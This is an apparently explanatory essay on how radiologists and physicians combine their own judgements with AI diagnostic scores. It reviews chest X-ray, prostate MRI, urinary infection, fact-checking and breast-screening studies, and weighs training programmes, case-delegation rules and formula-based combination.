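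At the end of the study, 104 participants commented on the software. The researchers used a language model to sort the comments, and it classified two participants as confused by the software and 57 as finding it helpful. Radiologists can evidently misuse a system they believe they understand, so a satisfaction survey is a poor test of training.

The paper describes the fifty training examples as X-rays with the software's output, and mentions neither a diagnosis nor feedback on participants' own answers. A radiologist can learn from such examples how often CheXpert gives a score of 30%, but not how many of those patients are ill, or how many are ill when the radiologist's own estimate is also 30%. To learn that, they would have to make many combined judgements and find out how accurate they were. Practice alone and the bonus for accuracy were not substitutes for this feedback.

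### Feedback on overall accuracy

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave radiologists feedback on their decisions. Eight radiologists looked for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans, and the researchers checked their diagnoses against biopsy results. In the first part of the study, each radiologist read 75 cases. For each case, they made a diagnosis, saw the software's yes-or-no answer with an outline of any suspicious area, and then made a final diagnosis. The software didn't display a confidence level.

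At least 30 days later, each radiologist saw a page of results from the first part. It gave the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity of the radiologist alone, the radiologist with the software, and the software alone. It also gave the number of disagreements, how often the radiologist had switched, and how many switches were correct. After answering a question about these figures, the radiologists read 100 cases, including 50 from the first part. This time they saw the software's answer from the start.

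On the 50 repeated cases, the radiologists' accuracy with the software was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it, not a significant difference. The software alone was right in 70%. Over all cases, the radiologists' final diagnosis matched the software's 75.5% of the time in the first part and 78.4% in the second. They may have relied on it more in the second part, but half the cases in that part were new, and the software was more accurate on the second set. Chen and colleagues also introduced the feedback and the earlier display of the software's answer together, so nobody can tell which caused any real change.

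The feedback should have favoured the software, because the published counts imply that it had been more accurate than seven of the eight radiologists were unaided, and exactly as accurate as the eighth. Yet the radiologists' average trust in it fell from 3 out of 5 after the first part to 2.5 after the second. Eight people's ratings are weak evidence, but they give no sign that the figures increased anyone's trust.

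One weakness of the feedback is that a radiologist can't tell from an overall total which decisions to change. A breakdown of the final diagnoses that went against the software would be more useful, and the published counts make this possible.

| Radiologist's final diagnosis | Correct before the feedback | Correct after the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, after a negative from the software | 16 of 79 (20%) | 15 of 101 (15%) |
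| No cancer, after a positive from the software | 48 of 68 (71%) | 46 of 72 (64%) |

Radiologists were usually wrong when they overruled a negative AI result and usually right when they overruled a positive one. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, they should have accepted many more of the negative results, while rejecting the positive ones made little difference.

Even if the radiologists considered a missed cancer much worse than that, no single weighting would justify both the negatives and the positives they overruled in the first part. A miss would have to be about four times as bad as a false alarm to justify the overruled negatives as a group, but less than two and a half times as bad to justify the overruled positives. The feedback page didn't separate the two kinds of disagreement, so the radiologists would have had trouble seeing the problem.

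The individual figures were also based on very few cases. Two of the radiologists had switched only twice in the first part, once correctly and once incorrectly, so they could hardly learn from their figures when to switch.

### Telling people about the overlap

An explicit warning about shared evidence may not be enough either. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians descriptions of hypothetical patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of a bacterial infection, saw one test result, and estimated it again. Some physicians, chosen at random, saw the result of an AI tool, and the others saw the result of a urine dipstick, a test they use routinely.

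Both had a stated sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 60%, so a positive result should double the odds of infection and a negative one should divide them by three. The table uses the weights that Huang and colleagues estimated, for a patient whose initial probability of infection is 50%.

| Result | Correct estimate | Estimate if the result came from a dipstick | Estimate if it came from the AI tool |
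|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The physicians used the dipstick almost perfectly. They changed their judgements 41% less on average in response to the AI tool, partly because about a third barely responded to it. But even those who responded gave its negative results too little weight.

Huang and colleagues attribute this to medical training. Doctors learn that a negative result from a sensitive test is good for ruling out a disease, and they know that the dipstick is a sensitive test. They had no such rule for the AI tool and didn't get one from the figures for its sensitivity and specificity. If this explanation is right, physicians can learn to weigh a result correctly, which is encouraging.

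Physicians had more trouble accounting for overlap between the AI result and other evidence. In a second stage, they saw three more patients, each with a dipstick result and an AI result that agreed. One group learned that the AI tool had already used the dipstick result in its prediction, and saw a reminder of this on every decision screen. The other group learned that it hadn't. Two positive results should have multiplied the odds of infection by about 4.2 on average if they were independent, and by about 2.4 if the AI result already included the dipstick. Both groups multiplied the odds by about 3.

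The physicians gave the software too much weight when its evidence overlapped with their own, and too little when it didn't. A general warning to discount the software would reduce the first error but increase the second, so physicians have to learn to respond differently in the two situations.

The mistake also affected treatment. For similar patients at low risk of infection, physicians prescribed antibiotics almost twice as often after a positive AI result and a redundant positive dipstick as after an equally accurate AI result alone.

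The patients were hypothetical, and the physicians received no feedback. Neither this experiment nor the prostate study taught participants a method for combining two readings and then tested them on new cases. The results therefore suggest which approaches are too weak, but not how well a better one would work.

### An exercise for each error

The training programme proposed below would give radiologists a separate exercise for each error. It is based on how the errors arise, and there is no evidence yet that it improves accuracy.

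| Error | Exercise |
|---|---|
| Poorly calibrated probabilities | Feedback on how often findings were present when the trainee gave them 10%, 30% and so on |
| Misreading the strength of a score | Interpreting the same score at different base rates |
| Dependence neglect | Pairs of cases in which the score either adds evidence or repeats the trainee's own |
| Underweighting | Disagreements with the software, scored separately for its positives and negatives |

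Feedback on calibration requires many cases. Suppose a trainee gives each of 40 findings a 30% probability of being present, and this probability is correct. By chance, anywhere from 7 to 17 of the findings could easily be present, so the trainee could see a rate of 18% or 43% and change a habit that needed no correction. To measure the rate to within about 5 percentage points, the trainer would need more than 300 such readings. The feedback should also separate clear cases from difficult ones, so that trainees don't simply lower every probability.

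In the base-rate exercise, the trainee learns that a score of 30% can be evidence for or against a disease. It multiplies the odds of disease by 3.9 where 10% of patients have the disease, but by 0.43 where half of them do. This lesson could do harm by itself, because it teaches the ratio for all the hospital's patients, which radiologists misuse when they neglect dependence. The trainee also has to learn to ask how much the score changes the odds for patients whose images look like the one being read.

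The exercise on disagreements should include the software's errors at the rate they occur in practice. If trainers include too many, radiologists will learn to distrust software that is usually right, and if they include too few, radiologists will defer too readily. This exercise is the least justified of the four, because the evidence of underweighting is much weaker than the evidence of dependence neglect.

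### One pair of cases

To correct dependence neglect, trainees need a way to tell whether the AI's score adds new evidence or repeats evidence they have already used. One possible clue is the source of their own suspicion. CheXpert uses only the X-ray, so its score is more likely to repeat the evidence behind a suspicion based on the image than behind one based on the patient's history.

In this invented exercise, the trainee works at the hospital where 10% of patients have pneumonia and should recommend follow-up when the probability of pneumonia is above one third. The trainee gives the answers that the weights from the chest X-ray experiment predict.

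| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| What the trainee sees | A hazy patch, and no suspicious history | An X-ray that looks clear, and a history of cough and fever |
| Trainee's unaided estimate | 30% | 30% |
| Software's score | 30% | 30% |
| Trainee's second estimate | 40%, with follow-up | 40%, with follow-up |
| Feedback | Of 200 earlier patients like this, 60 had pneumonia (30%) | Of 130 earlier patients like this, 81 had pneumonia (62%) |
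| Explanation | The software responded to the patch you had already considered | The software responded to a faint pattern you had missed, and it had not seen the history |

The trainee gave both patients the same answer, which was too high for the first and too low for the second. Seeing the cases side by side makes this obvious. After several pairs, the trainee would judge new cases without the explanation, to test whether they could recognise the difference.

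The feedback gives the frequency in a group because trainees would often learn the wrong lesson from one patient's diagnosis. Thirty of every 100 patients like the first have pneumonia, and a trainee who learned only that this patient had it would conclude that raising the estimate was right.

Training should also explain how the AI tool works. Huang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who start with a wrong idea of how something works are unlikely to correct it through feedback alone. In their own experiment, physicians who mentioned that the AI tool used more data than they had were more likely to use its results. Knowing what data the tool has and hasn't used could therefore help radiologists decide when to follow it and when to discount it.

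A third type of case could show an update in the wrong direction. The trainee would see the kind of patch that the software usually scores well above 30%, so a score of 30% should lower the trainee's estimate. To recognise this, the trainee would need to know how the software normally scores similar patches.

Building these exercises would require a large library of cases with proven diagnoses, software scores and unaided readings from several radiologists. The public data from the chest X-ray experiment include the scores and readings but not proven diagnoses, and they cover only 324 patients, too few to find 130 or 200 similar ones for each exercise. The clue will also be less reliable in practice than in the example, because a radiologist's suspicion often comes from both the image and the history. When it does, the score repeats some of the evidence the radiologist has already used, and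 the right answer lies somewhere in between.

### Why "trust the software more" could backfire

If a hospital told radiologists who underweight good software to trust it more, this would raise *b*, the weight on the software's evidence in the weighted formula. But if the radiologists still ignored the overlap between the software's evidence and their own, they would give more weight to evidence they had already counted.

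The table shows what would happen at the same hospital if a score of 30% only repeats what the radiologist has seen. The weight on the radiologist's own evidence stays at 0.88.

| Weight on the software (*b*) | Radiologist who starts at 30% ends at | Lowest unaided estimate that leads to follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 40% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 18% |
| 1 | 65% | 9% |

No patient with an unaided estimate below one third should get a follow-up, because the score adds no information. Radiologists who gave the score the estimated weight of 0.26 would follow up patients between 24% and 33%, and those who gave it full weight would follow up everyone from 9% upwards.

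The same advice would help in other cases, such as the earlier disagreement between a radiologist at 75% and software at 5%. A weight of 1 would bring the radiologist's estimate to 24%, close to the correct 27%, and prevent the mistaken follow-up.

The gains from relying on the software more might not make up for the losses. By Agarwal and colleagues' classification, a radiologist who gave the software full weight and ignored the overlap between its evidence and their own would update too far or in the wrong direction in about three quarters of readings. The low weight radiologists currently give the software limits these errors. They should therefore learn to recognise shared evidence before being encouraged to rely on the software more.

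The prostate study gives a more practical reason for caution. Its radiologists would have gained from accepting more of the software's negative results, but accepting more of its positive results would have meant giving up many correct rejections. It would have been better to advise them to trust the negative results more than to give general advice to trust the software.

### New versions and fading skills

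Some of what radiologists learn about one system will be wrong for the next. With the badly calibrated pneumonia software in the first invented example, a radiologist could learn to read a score of 0.5 as a 20% chance of pneumonia and a score of 0.3 as 10%. If the manufacturer then corrected the software so that a score of 0.4 meant a 40% chance, a radiologist who kept the old conversion would read that score as about 15% and recommend no follow-up. For every 100 such patients, the missed cases would cause 80 units of harm, compared with 60 from following up all 100.

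The clue about shared evidence can also become outdated. If a new version of the software uses the doctor's referral notes as well as the X-ray, a cough that only the radiologist used to take into account becomes shared evidence. Trainees who had learned that the software never uses the history would count the cough twice. The habit of asking what information the software uses should still be useful, but they would need new facts and new practice cases.

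Skills may also fade even if the software doesn't change. The prostate study can't show how long the effects of feedback last, because the radiologists saw their results immediately before the second part. The Danish survey was also too short to measure fading, since physicians completed it in a median of about 20 minutes.

Routine work may not refresh the training, because radiologists get uneven feedback. They may hear that a patient they sent for more tests was healthy, but are less likely to hear about a disease they missed in a patient who had no more tests. Experience can change how often radiologists overrule software, as it may have done in the pulmonary embolism study, but it doesn't necessarily make their decisions better. A hospital could provide more balanced feedback by regularly giving radiologists a few old cases with known diagnoses, some to be read without the software.

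### How to test the programme

A trial could randomly assign radiologists to four groups. All of them would get the same kind of instruction as CheXpert's readers and would practise on the same number of cases, so that extra practice couldn't explain a difference between groups. The first group would get no feedback, the second would get feedback on its own calibration, the third would practise on paired cases, and the fourth would get both the calibration feedback and the paired cases. This design would show whether each exercise helps and whether they work better together. The exercise on disagreements could wait for a later trial.

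After the training, every radiologist would read a set of new cases three times, twice unaided and once with the software, in random order and at least four weeks apart. To guard against regression to the mean, the researchers would use one unaided reading to sort the cases and the other to measure unaided accuracy.

The main outcome should be the harm from follow-up decisions. The researchers should decide in advance how much weight to give misses and false alarms, and report the harm for each combination of the radiologist's confidence and the AI's.

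| Radiologist | Software | What successful training should change |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Unsure | Smaller updates when the score repeats the reading, larger ones when it adds evidence |
| Unsure | Sure | Larger updates towards the software when it has new evidence |
| Sure | Unsure | Fewer correct readings abandoned |
| Sure | Sure, but disagrees | More of the software's corrections accepted, with a smaller increase in harm from its errors |

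The first row also distinguishes radiologists who have learned from training from those who just ignore all middling scores. Ignoring these scores might improve their results when the evidence is repeated, but they would then do worse when a score added something new. To show that they had learned to recognise shared evidence, they would have to update more when a score added something new than when it repeated evidence.

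An ordinary sample would contain too few cases in some of these groups. In the chest X-ray experiment, the standard error of the software's average effect was 0.4 percentage points with 227 radiologists. Comparing that effect between two halves of a similar sample would roughly double the standard error, to 0.8. If only a tenth of the cases fell into one group, the standard error of that comparison within the group would be about 2.5 points, and the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 7 points or more. Researchers should therefore select extra cases for the rarer combinations, using the software's score and other radiologists' unaided readings, without looking at the diagnosis. If they picked extra patients because they were ill, a score of 30% would no longer correspond to the same chance of disease as it does in the clinic.

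Six months later, the radiologists would read another set of new cases. A randomly chosen half of the radiologists would use the same version of the software, and the rest would use a version with different scores and inputs. Any decline in the first group would show how much the training had faded, and any further decline in the second group would show how much the training had depended on the old version.

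## Would it be better to divide the cases, or to combine the readings by formula?

A hospital could train radiologists to combine their own readings with the software's more accurately, or it could remove that task. It could divide the cases so that either the software or the radiologist decides each one, or it could collect both readings and combine them with a formula.

### Choosing who decides

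Agarwal and colleagues treat the division of cases as a problem of costs. A delegation rule uses the software's score for a finding to give the decision to the software alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the software. For each score, it picks the option with the lowest value of

*m* × *V* + *C*.

*V* is the expected harm from wrong decisions, measured in missed findings, with a false positive counted as about half a miss. *m* is the dollar cost of a missed finding, and *C* is the cost of the radiologist's time. Agarwal and colleagues set *C* at $10 whenever a radiologist reads the case, roughly what they paid per patient, and at zero for the software alone.

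In this invented example, a missed finding costs $1,000. Each cell shows the total cost per patient, with the harm per 100 patients in brackets.

| Software's score | Software alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with the software | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 (2) | $50 (4) | $40 (3) | Software alone |
| 30% | $300 (30) | $190 (18) | $220 (21) | Radiologist alone |
| 80% | $100 (10) | $130 (12) | $90 (8) | Radiologist with the software |

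At a score of 2%, the software helps the radiologist, but the hospital still does better using the software alone. At 30%, the radiologist does better without the software. If a miss cost only $50, the software would decide the cases in all three groups, because no radiologist could prevent enough harm to justify the $10 cost.

A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse with the AI's score than without it, and would cost the same either way. There would then be no reason for the rule to assign cases to the radiologist alone.

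### How the cases divide

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the harm under each option from their experimental data and solved the problem for airspace opacity. They didn't know how harmful a missed opacity is, so they tried a wide range of values.

| Cost of a missed finding | Radiologists as they behaved | Radiologists who combine evidence correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Below $100 | Software decides almost everything | Software decides almost everything |
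| Very high | Radiologists read up to 51% of cases, mostly without the software | At $10,000, radiologists read 79% of cases, all with the software |

The $10 fee per patient explains the first row. If a miss costs $100, paying a radiologist is worthwhile only if they prevent the equivalent of at least 10 missed findings per 100 patients. Unaided radiologists' own errors were equivalent to about 12.4 misses per 100 patients, so the software would have to be far worse than they are to justify the fee. If a miss costs $10,000, preventing the equivalent of one per 1,000 patients is enough. The second row is more realistic for a serious disease.

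Even with the ideal radiologist, the software alone decides 21% of the cases, because the two would make the same decision and having the radiologist read the scan would only add cost. With real radiologists, the software alone decides at least 49%. Compared with having a radiologist read every case, the division that minimises harm saves $4.90 per patient and causes less harm.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated this result directly from decisions made with and without the software, not from the model of how radiologists weigh evidence, so it would hold even if radiologists misuse the scores for some reason other than dependence neglect. It still depends on the expert panel's answers and on the assumption that radiologists behave the same way under the rule as they did in the experiment. Choosing the best of three noisy estimates at every score also tends to make a rule look better than it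 is. Assisted and unaided radiologists differed little on average, so the split between those two options is probably the least certain part.

The results were similar when the researchers replaced the $10 with a charge of $3.60 for each minute of a radiologist's time. They were also similar for the second main finding, cardiomediastinal abnormality.

A bigger problem is that the analysis covers one finding at a time, while a radiologist checks an X-ray for any abnormality. If the software could decide half the cases for each of five findings, and these halves were statistically independent, only about 3% of X-rays would need no radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues say their approach suits cases where the referring doctor has one finding in mind. In other cases, the hospital would save much less of the radiologist's time, although it could still decide which scores to show.

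The best division also changes as software improves. The following figures come from the formula for expected loss in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, with a precision of 1 for the initial belief and 2 for the human's evidence. If the software's precision is also 2, a human who counts shared evidence twice still does better with the software than either does alone, unless the human already has more than 83% of the software's information. If the software's precision is 4, the software alone does better than the assisted human once that share exceeds 35%. The human has less to add to better software, but double counting still increases the expected loss.

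### When radiologists know why a case reached them

In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists working without the software read a mix of easy and hard cases and didn't know which were which. Under a delegation rule, they would know that the software had passed the case to them, which would change what they expected to find.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) studied this effect in fact-checking. Members of the public judged whether statements were true, sometimes with a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, an AI model. About 65% of the statements were true, and participants knew this.

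Suppose the AI accepts every statement it gives more than a 58% chance of being true, and people judge the rest without seeing its probability. True statements are much rarer among the rest. People who still expected 65% to be true judged 61.2% of these statements correctly. The researchers predict an accuracy of 65.3% if people know what kind of statements they are getting. A designer who assumed that accuracy stays fixed would underestimate how accurate people are and give them too few cases.

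The 65.3% is a prediction, but a related test supports it. The researchers sorted statements into three groups by the AI's probability and told participants only the group's average, which was 24%, 57% or 81%. In the lowest group, accuracy was 73%, compared with 61% among people who knew only the overall rate. In the highest group, it was 78% against 74%.

Radiologists would face a similar shift. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, and the software handles so many of the clear cases that 30% of the remaining patients have it. A radiologist sees signs that are 27/7 times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. If the radiologist still assumes the 10% base rate, they will put the chance of pneumonia at 30% and recommend no follow-up, when the new base rate makes it 62%.

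The higher figure is right only if the signs are independent of whatever made the software pass the case on. If the software passed it on because of the same hazy patch, the correct probability may still be 30%. Radiologists can infer something about the score from the routing, as they could from an "uncertain" label, so hiding the score removes only part of the problem. The hospital could make the routing less informative by adding a random sample of clear cases to the radiologist's list.

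The fact-checking experiment also went a step further than the radiology study, because the researchers tested their divisions on 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, people alone otherwise | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, people with the AI's probability otherwise | 74.9% |

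Dividing the cases achieved complementarity, since the methods in the last two rows both beat the AI alone. Showing people the AI's probability for the cases left to them added almost nothing (p = 0.44). In the last row, the AI decided the cases where its probability was below 33% or above 69%.

The fact-checking result, like the radiology result, favours dividing the cases, but for slightly different reasons. Showing middling probabilities made radiologists perform worse, whereas it simply didn't help the fact-checkers. The fact-checkers were also not experts and could do no more than search the web. When Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the fact-checking results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the best division still sent people a smaller but substantial share of the statements, though it was only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI.

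### Letting a formula do the weighing

A hospital that wants to use both readings on every case can have an algorithm combine them instead of the radiologist. The radiologist examines the image and the history without seeing the software's output, then records a probability. The algorithm combines this probability with the software's score, weighing them based on past cases for which the hospital has both readings and the diagnosis.

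In principle, combining the readings by formula removes both errors that Agarwal and colleagues found. The software's weight comes from the data, so habit can't make it too low. Fitting the formula to pairs of readings also accounts for the overlap between them. In the earlier example where a score of 30% should lower the radiologist's estimate, the formula would give the correct 18%.

The formula also corrects poor calibration, as long as people are consistent. Participants in the fact-checking experiment needed this correction, because 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

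But a formula can use only the numbers entered into it. In the training exercise, the radiologist and the software both gave a 30% chance of pneumonia to two groups of patients, but 60 of the 200 with a hazy patch had it, compared with 81 of the 130 with a suspicious history. A formula based only on the two 30% readings gives all 330 patients a 43% chance, so everyone gets a follow-up. If a missed case counts as 2 units of harm and an unnecessary follow-up as 1, this causes 189 units. Separating the groups and following up only the patients with a suspicious history causes 169.

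Radiologists could supply the missing information by reporting one probability from the image alone and another after reading the history. The formula could then give the software's score more weight when the suspicion came from the history. Reporting two probabilities would take radiologists more time.

A hospital might gain only a little from combining the readings by formula. For chest X-rays, the combination that Agarwal and colleagues estimated had only a slightly higher AUC than CheXpert alone. In fact-checking, a formula that used both people's answers and the AI's probabilities reached 75.3%, barely above the 74.9% from dividing the cases. People had already seen the AI's probability when they answered, so this isn't quite a test of having them commit to an answer first. Radiologists also have more to contribute than the fact-checkers did, because they can read a clinical history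 that the software lacks.

### What a formula needs

The formula depends on radiologists reporting their estimates honestly. A radiologist who worries about missed disease might exaggerate to make sure the patient gets a follow-up, and a little exaggeration can be enough. Suppose the software's evidence is independent and multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 27/7. If the radiologist reports 10%, the formula gives 30%, which is below the follow-up threshold of one third. If the radiologist reports 12%, the formula gives 34%, which is above it.

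Refitting the formula wouldn't end the problem. If the refitted formula treated this radiologist's 12% as 10%, the radiologist would have to report more than 12% to get the same result. Agarwal and colleagues leave strategic reporting for future work, and they assume it doesn't happen when they estimate what ideal use of both readings would achieve.

Three measures could partly solve this problem. The hospital could have radiologists commit to a probability before they see the AI's score, so that they can't know which small exaggeration would change the decision. It could agree the threshold with them in advance, so that nobody has to distort a probability to express a view about how serious a miss is. It could also score their probabilities against later diagnoses with a rule that rewards honest estimates, like the one behind the accuracy bonus in the chest X-ray experiment.

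Having the software exaggerate its confidence has a similar weakness. If people give the AI too little weight, its designer might have it report 75% confidence as 100%. In the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a designer who expected people to take such numbers at face value would predict an accuracy of 74.7%. Once people learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% expected without exaggeration.

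The formula also needs a lot of data. Suppose a hospital divided each reading into ten ranges and wanted about 300 past cases for every combination. It would need at least 30,000 cases with known diagnoses, and many more because some combinations are rare. A smooth equation needs fewer, but it can be wrong where there are few cases, such as when the radiologist and the software disagree and both report high confidence. The hospital would have to refit the formula after a software update, and perhaps for each radiologist.

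Finally, someone has to take responsibility for the diagnosis. Suppose the radiologist thinks a patient has a 60% chance of cancer and the formula gives 18%. If the radiologist can overrule the formula, the errors it was meant to prevent can return. If not, the radiologist can hardly take responsibility for the diagnosis, and the US rule for cancer-characterising software leaves diagnosis to the clinical user. A workable compromise might be to let the radiologist overrule the formula after writing down a reason, so that the hospital could later check which reasons were good.

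### Does it help to commit first without a formula?

Some hospitals might adopt only the first half of this procedure. The radiologist would make a provisional diagnosis, see the software's output, and then decide whether to change the diagnosis. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, in *Who Goes First?* (2022).

Each radiologist looked for 33 findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the software's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers. The software showed its confidence for every finding and marked any at 60% or above with a red triangle. A finding counted as present if at least half of a separate group of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

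| | Software shown from the start | Provisional answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported when the software flagged them | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the software was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the software was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only the findings on which radiologists usually agree. Committing first seems to have protected the radiologists slightly from the software's mistakes, but also to have slightly reduced how much it helped them. Both the differences and the groups are small.

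Overall accuracy is not very informative here because only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings were present. A radiologist who reported none would have scored 93%, higher than either group and just below the software's 94%.

The second group rarely changed their answers, revising only 70 of 10,560. Where they had initially disagreed with the software, they changed about one answer in twenty. Radiologists who saw the output from the start were more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. People may regard a case as closed once they have recorded an answer.

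Late advice sometimes has more influence than this. In the Milan mammography simulation, radiologists followed wrong recommendations about as often when they saw them after making their own decision as when they saw them before. Those radiologists only had to classify each mammogram as suspicious or not, while the veterinary radiologists would have had to revisit a long list of findings.

Having radiologists commit to a reading before they see the software's output preserves an independent reading, but they may then leave the software's evidence unused. Committing first is therefore a poor remedy by itself for underweighting that evidence. It is a good first step if a formula then combines the two readings, because the formula won't favour the radiologist's answer just because it came first. Committing first need not take longer either. Both groups of veterinary radiologists averaged about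 190 seconds per X-ray, although the times varied so much that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

Breast screening programmes have gone further than most of radiology in using AI scores to divide the work. In several European countries, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, although the great majority of the women are healthy. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian proposal for software to read first and send only high-risk examinations to a radiologist. In a retrospective analysis of 30,724 examinations, this would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

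If 97.3% of those cancers are in the 30% of examinations that reach the radiologist, cancer is more than three times as common in that group as in the full set. The retrospective figures can't show how radiologists would respond to that change. Two large studies have used less drastic divisions in practice.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with software. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk mammograms, marks on suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues published the detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues published the results on interval cancers in *The Lancet* in 2026. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a normal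 screening result and the next screening.

Germany's PRAIM study, which Eisemann and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, followed 463,094 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of whom were screened with AI software. The software labelled some mammograms as normal. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that it had rated highly suspicious, the software showed an alert marking the suspicious area, with a prompt to look again. Mammograms in between got neither a label nor an alert.

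| | MASAI, with software | MASAI, standard | PRAIM, with software | PRAIM, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 21 | 19 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | – | – |
| Radiologists' readings | 44% fewer | Two per woman | Two per woman | Two per woman |

Detection rose in both studies with little change in recalls. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so higher detection isn't automatically a benefit. Interval cancers are a better check, since many are cancers that screening missed. In MASAI they were no more common with the software, despite far fewer readings. Their rate was 12% lower, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. The 2025 PRAIM paper doesn't report interval cancers.

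MASAI is the stronger evidence because it was randomised. In PRAIM, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. The researchers adjusted for this, but if radiologists used the software more often for suspicious mammograms, that choice may still explain some of the difference between the groups.

### Why the chest X-ray result can still be right

These successes are consistent with the lack of improvement in the chest X-ray experiment. Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists' readings with and without the software, whereas MASAI compared two ways of organising a screening programme. MASAI's software could be valuable just by directing second readers to the women who most needed them, even if no individual radiologist read better.

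These workflows also leave radiologists with less to judge. CheXpert's users had to decide what a score of 30% added to their own impression. Radiologists in PRAIM had to respond only when the software's confidence was very high, and they saw an alert only after judging the mammogram normal. The software showed nothing for mammograms in the middle range, where CheXpert's users lost accuracy. Avoiding that range is also the aim of the three-zone display.

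The tasks differ as well. In screening, radiologists look for one disease, which fewer than one woman in 100 has, and decide whether to recall each woman. In the chest X-ray study, they estimated the probabilities of many findings in patients whom a doctor already had reason to examine. Screening software is built for that one disease, whereas CheXpert is an academic system from 2019. A biopsy can also confirm a cancer suspected at screening, while the chest X-ray readings could be compared only with a panel's opinion.

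The screening results also don't show that the radiologists combined the evidence well. In MASAI they saw the AI's score and marks, so the trial can't separate the effect of using AI to route cases from the effect of showing radiologists its output. They may have ignored some useful scores or been misled by others, and still have detected more cancers because the programme as a whole was better.

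### Should the software ever decide alone?

In both MASAI and PRAIM, every mammogram was read by at least one radiologist, whereas the delegation rule for chest X-rays leaves about half the decisions to the software.

Some researchers favour a clearer division of work but don't yet want AI to have this much autonomy. Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar argue for separate roles in an editorial that RSNA (2025) summarises. AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* describes one arrangement in which the radiologist reads the image and AI turns the findings into a concise written conclusion. In another, AI prepares the clinical background before the radiologist reads the image. Neither arrangement requires the radiologist and AI to both judge the same shadow. Rajpurkar is also an author of the chest X-ray experiment, so the editorial isn't independent support for that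 experiment's conclusions.

*Beyond autonomy* (2026) argues that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors. It accepts that ChestLink, an autonomous system with European certification, reaches 99.9% sensitivity in chest X-ray screening, but says that real-world use exposes basic limitations. Nina Kottler says in Radiology Today that patients don't want AI systems to care for them autonomously. She may be right, although patients might feel differently if the alternative were a long wait for a radiologist.

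Liability is the most immediate obstacle. When a radiologist signs the report, an injured patient knows whom to hold responsible. If the software decides alone, the manufacturer, the hospital and whoever set the threshold can each blame the others. A contract or a law could assign responsibility in advance, but a manufacturer that accepted it would probably charge for the software's decisions to cover the risk. Rajpurkar suggests independent certification bodies, according to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. Certification could establish which cases a system may decide, but not who compensates a patient when a certified system is wrong.

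Even when software has a sensitivity of 99.9%, it is hard to rule out failures on rare diseases. To be reasonably sure that the software misses no more than one case in 1,000 of a disease, a hospital would need to check about 3,000 cases of it without finding a miss. If the disease appears in one X-ray in 10,000, finding that many cases would take about 30 million X-rays. The software could miss such a disease every time and still have an excellent overall record. It would also repeat the mistake at every hospital that used it, whereas two radiologists often make different mistakes.

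Radiologists miss rare diseases too, so the software's record should be compared with theirs. A hospital can also limit the harm from errors by sending a random sample of the software's cases to radiologists who don't know the software's answer. If they checked 2% of 100,000 automated X-rays a year, or 2,000, they would soon find a fault that appeared after an equipment change and affected one X-ray in 50, but probably not one that affected one in 10,000.

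The third objection is that radiologists will lose skills they no longer use. If software handles the clear X-rays, trainees will see fewer normal lungs to compare with abnormal ones as they learn. But radiologists who see the software's answer on every case may lose skills as well. Under the delegation rule, they would read most of their cases unaided, including many that are difficult for the software. The random sample of clear cases used to check the software would also give trainees normal lungs to study.
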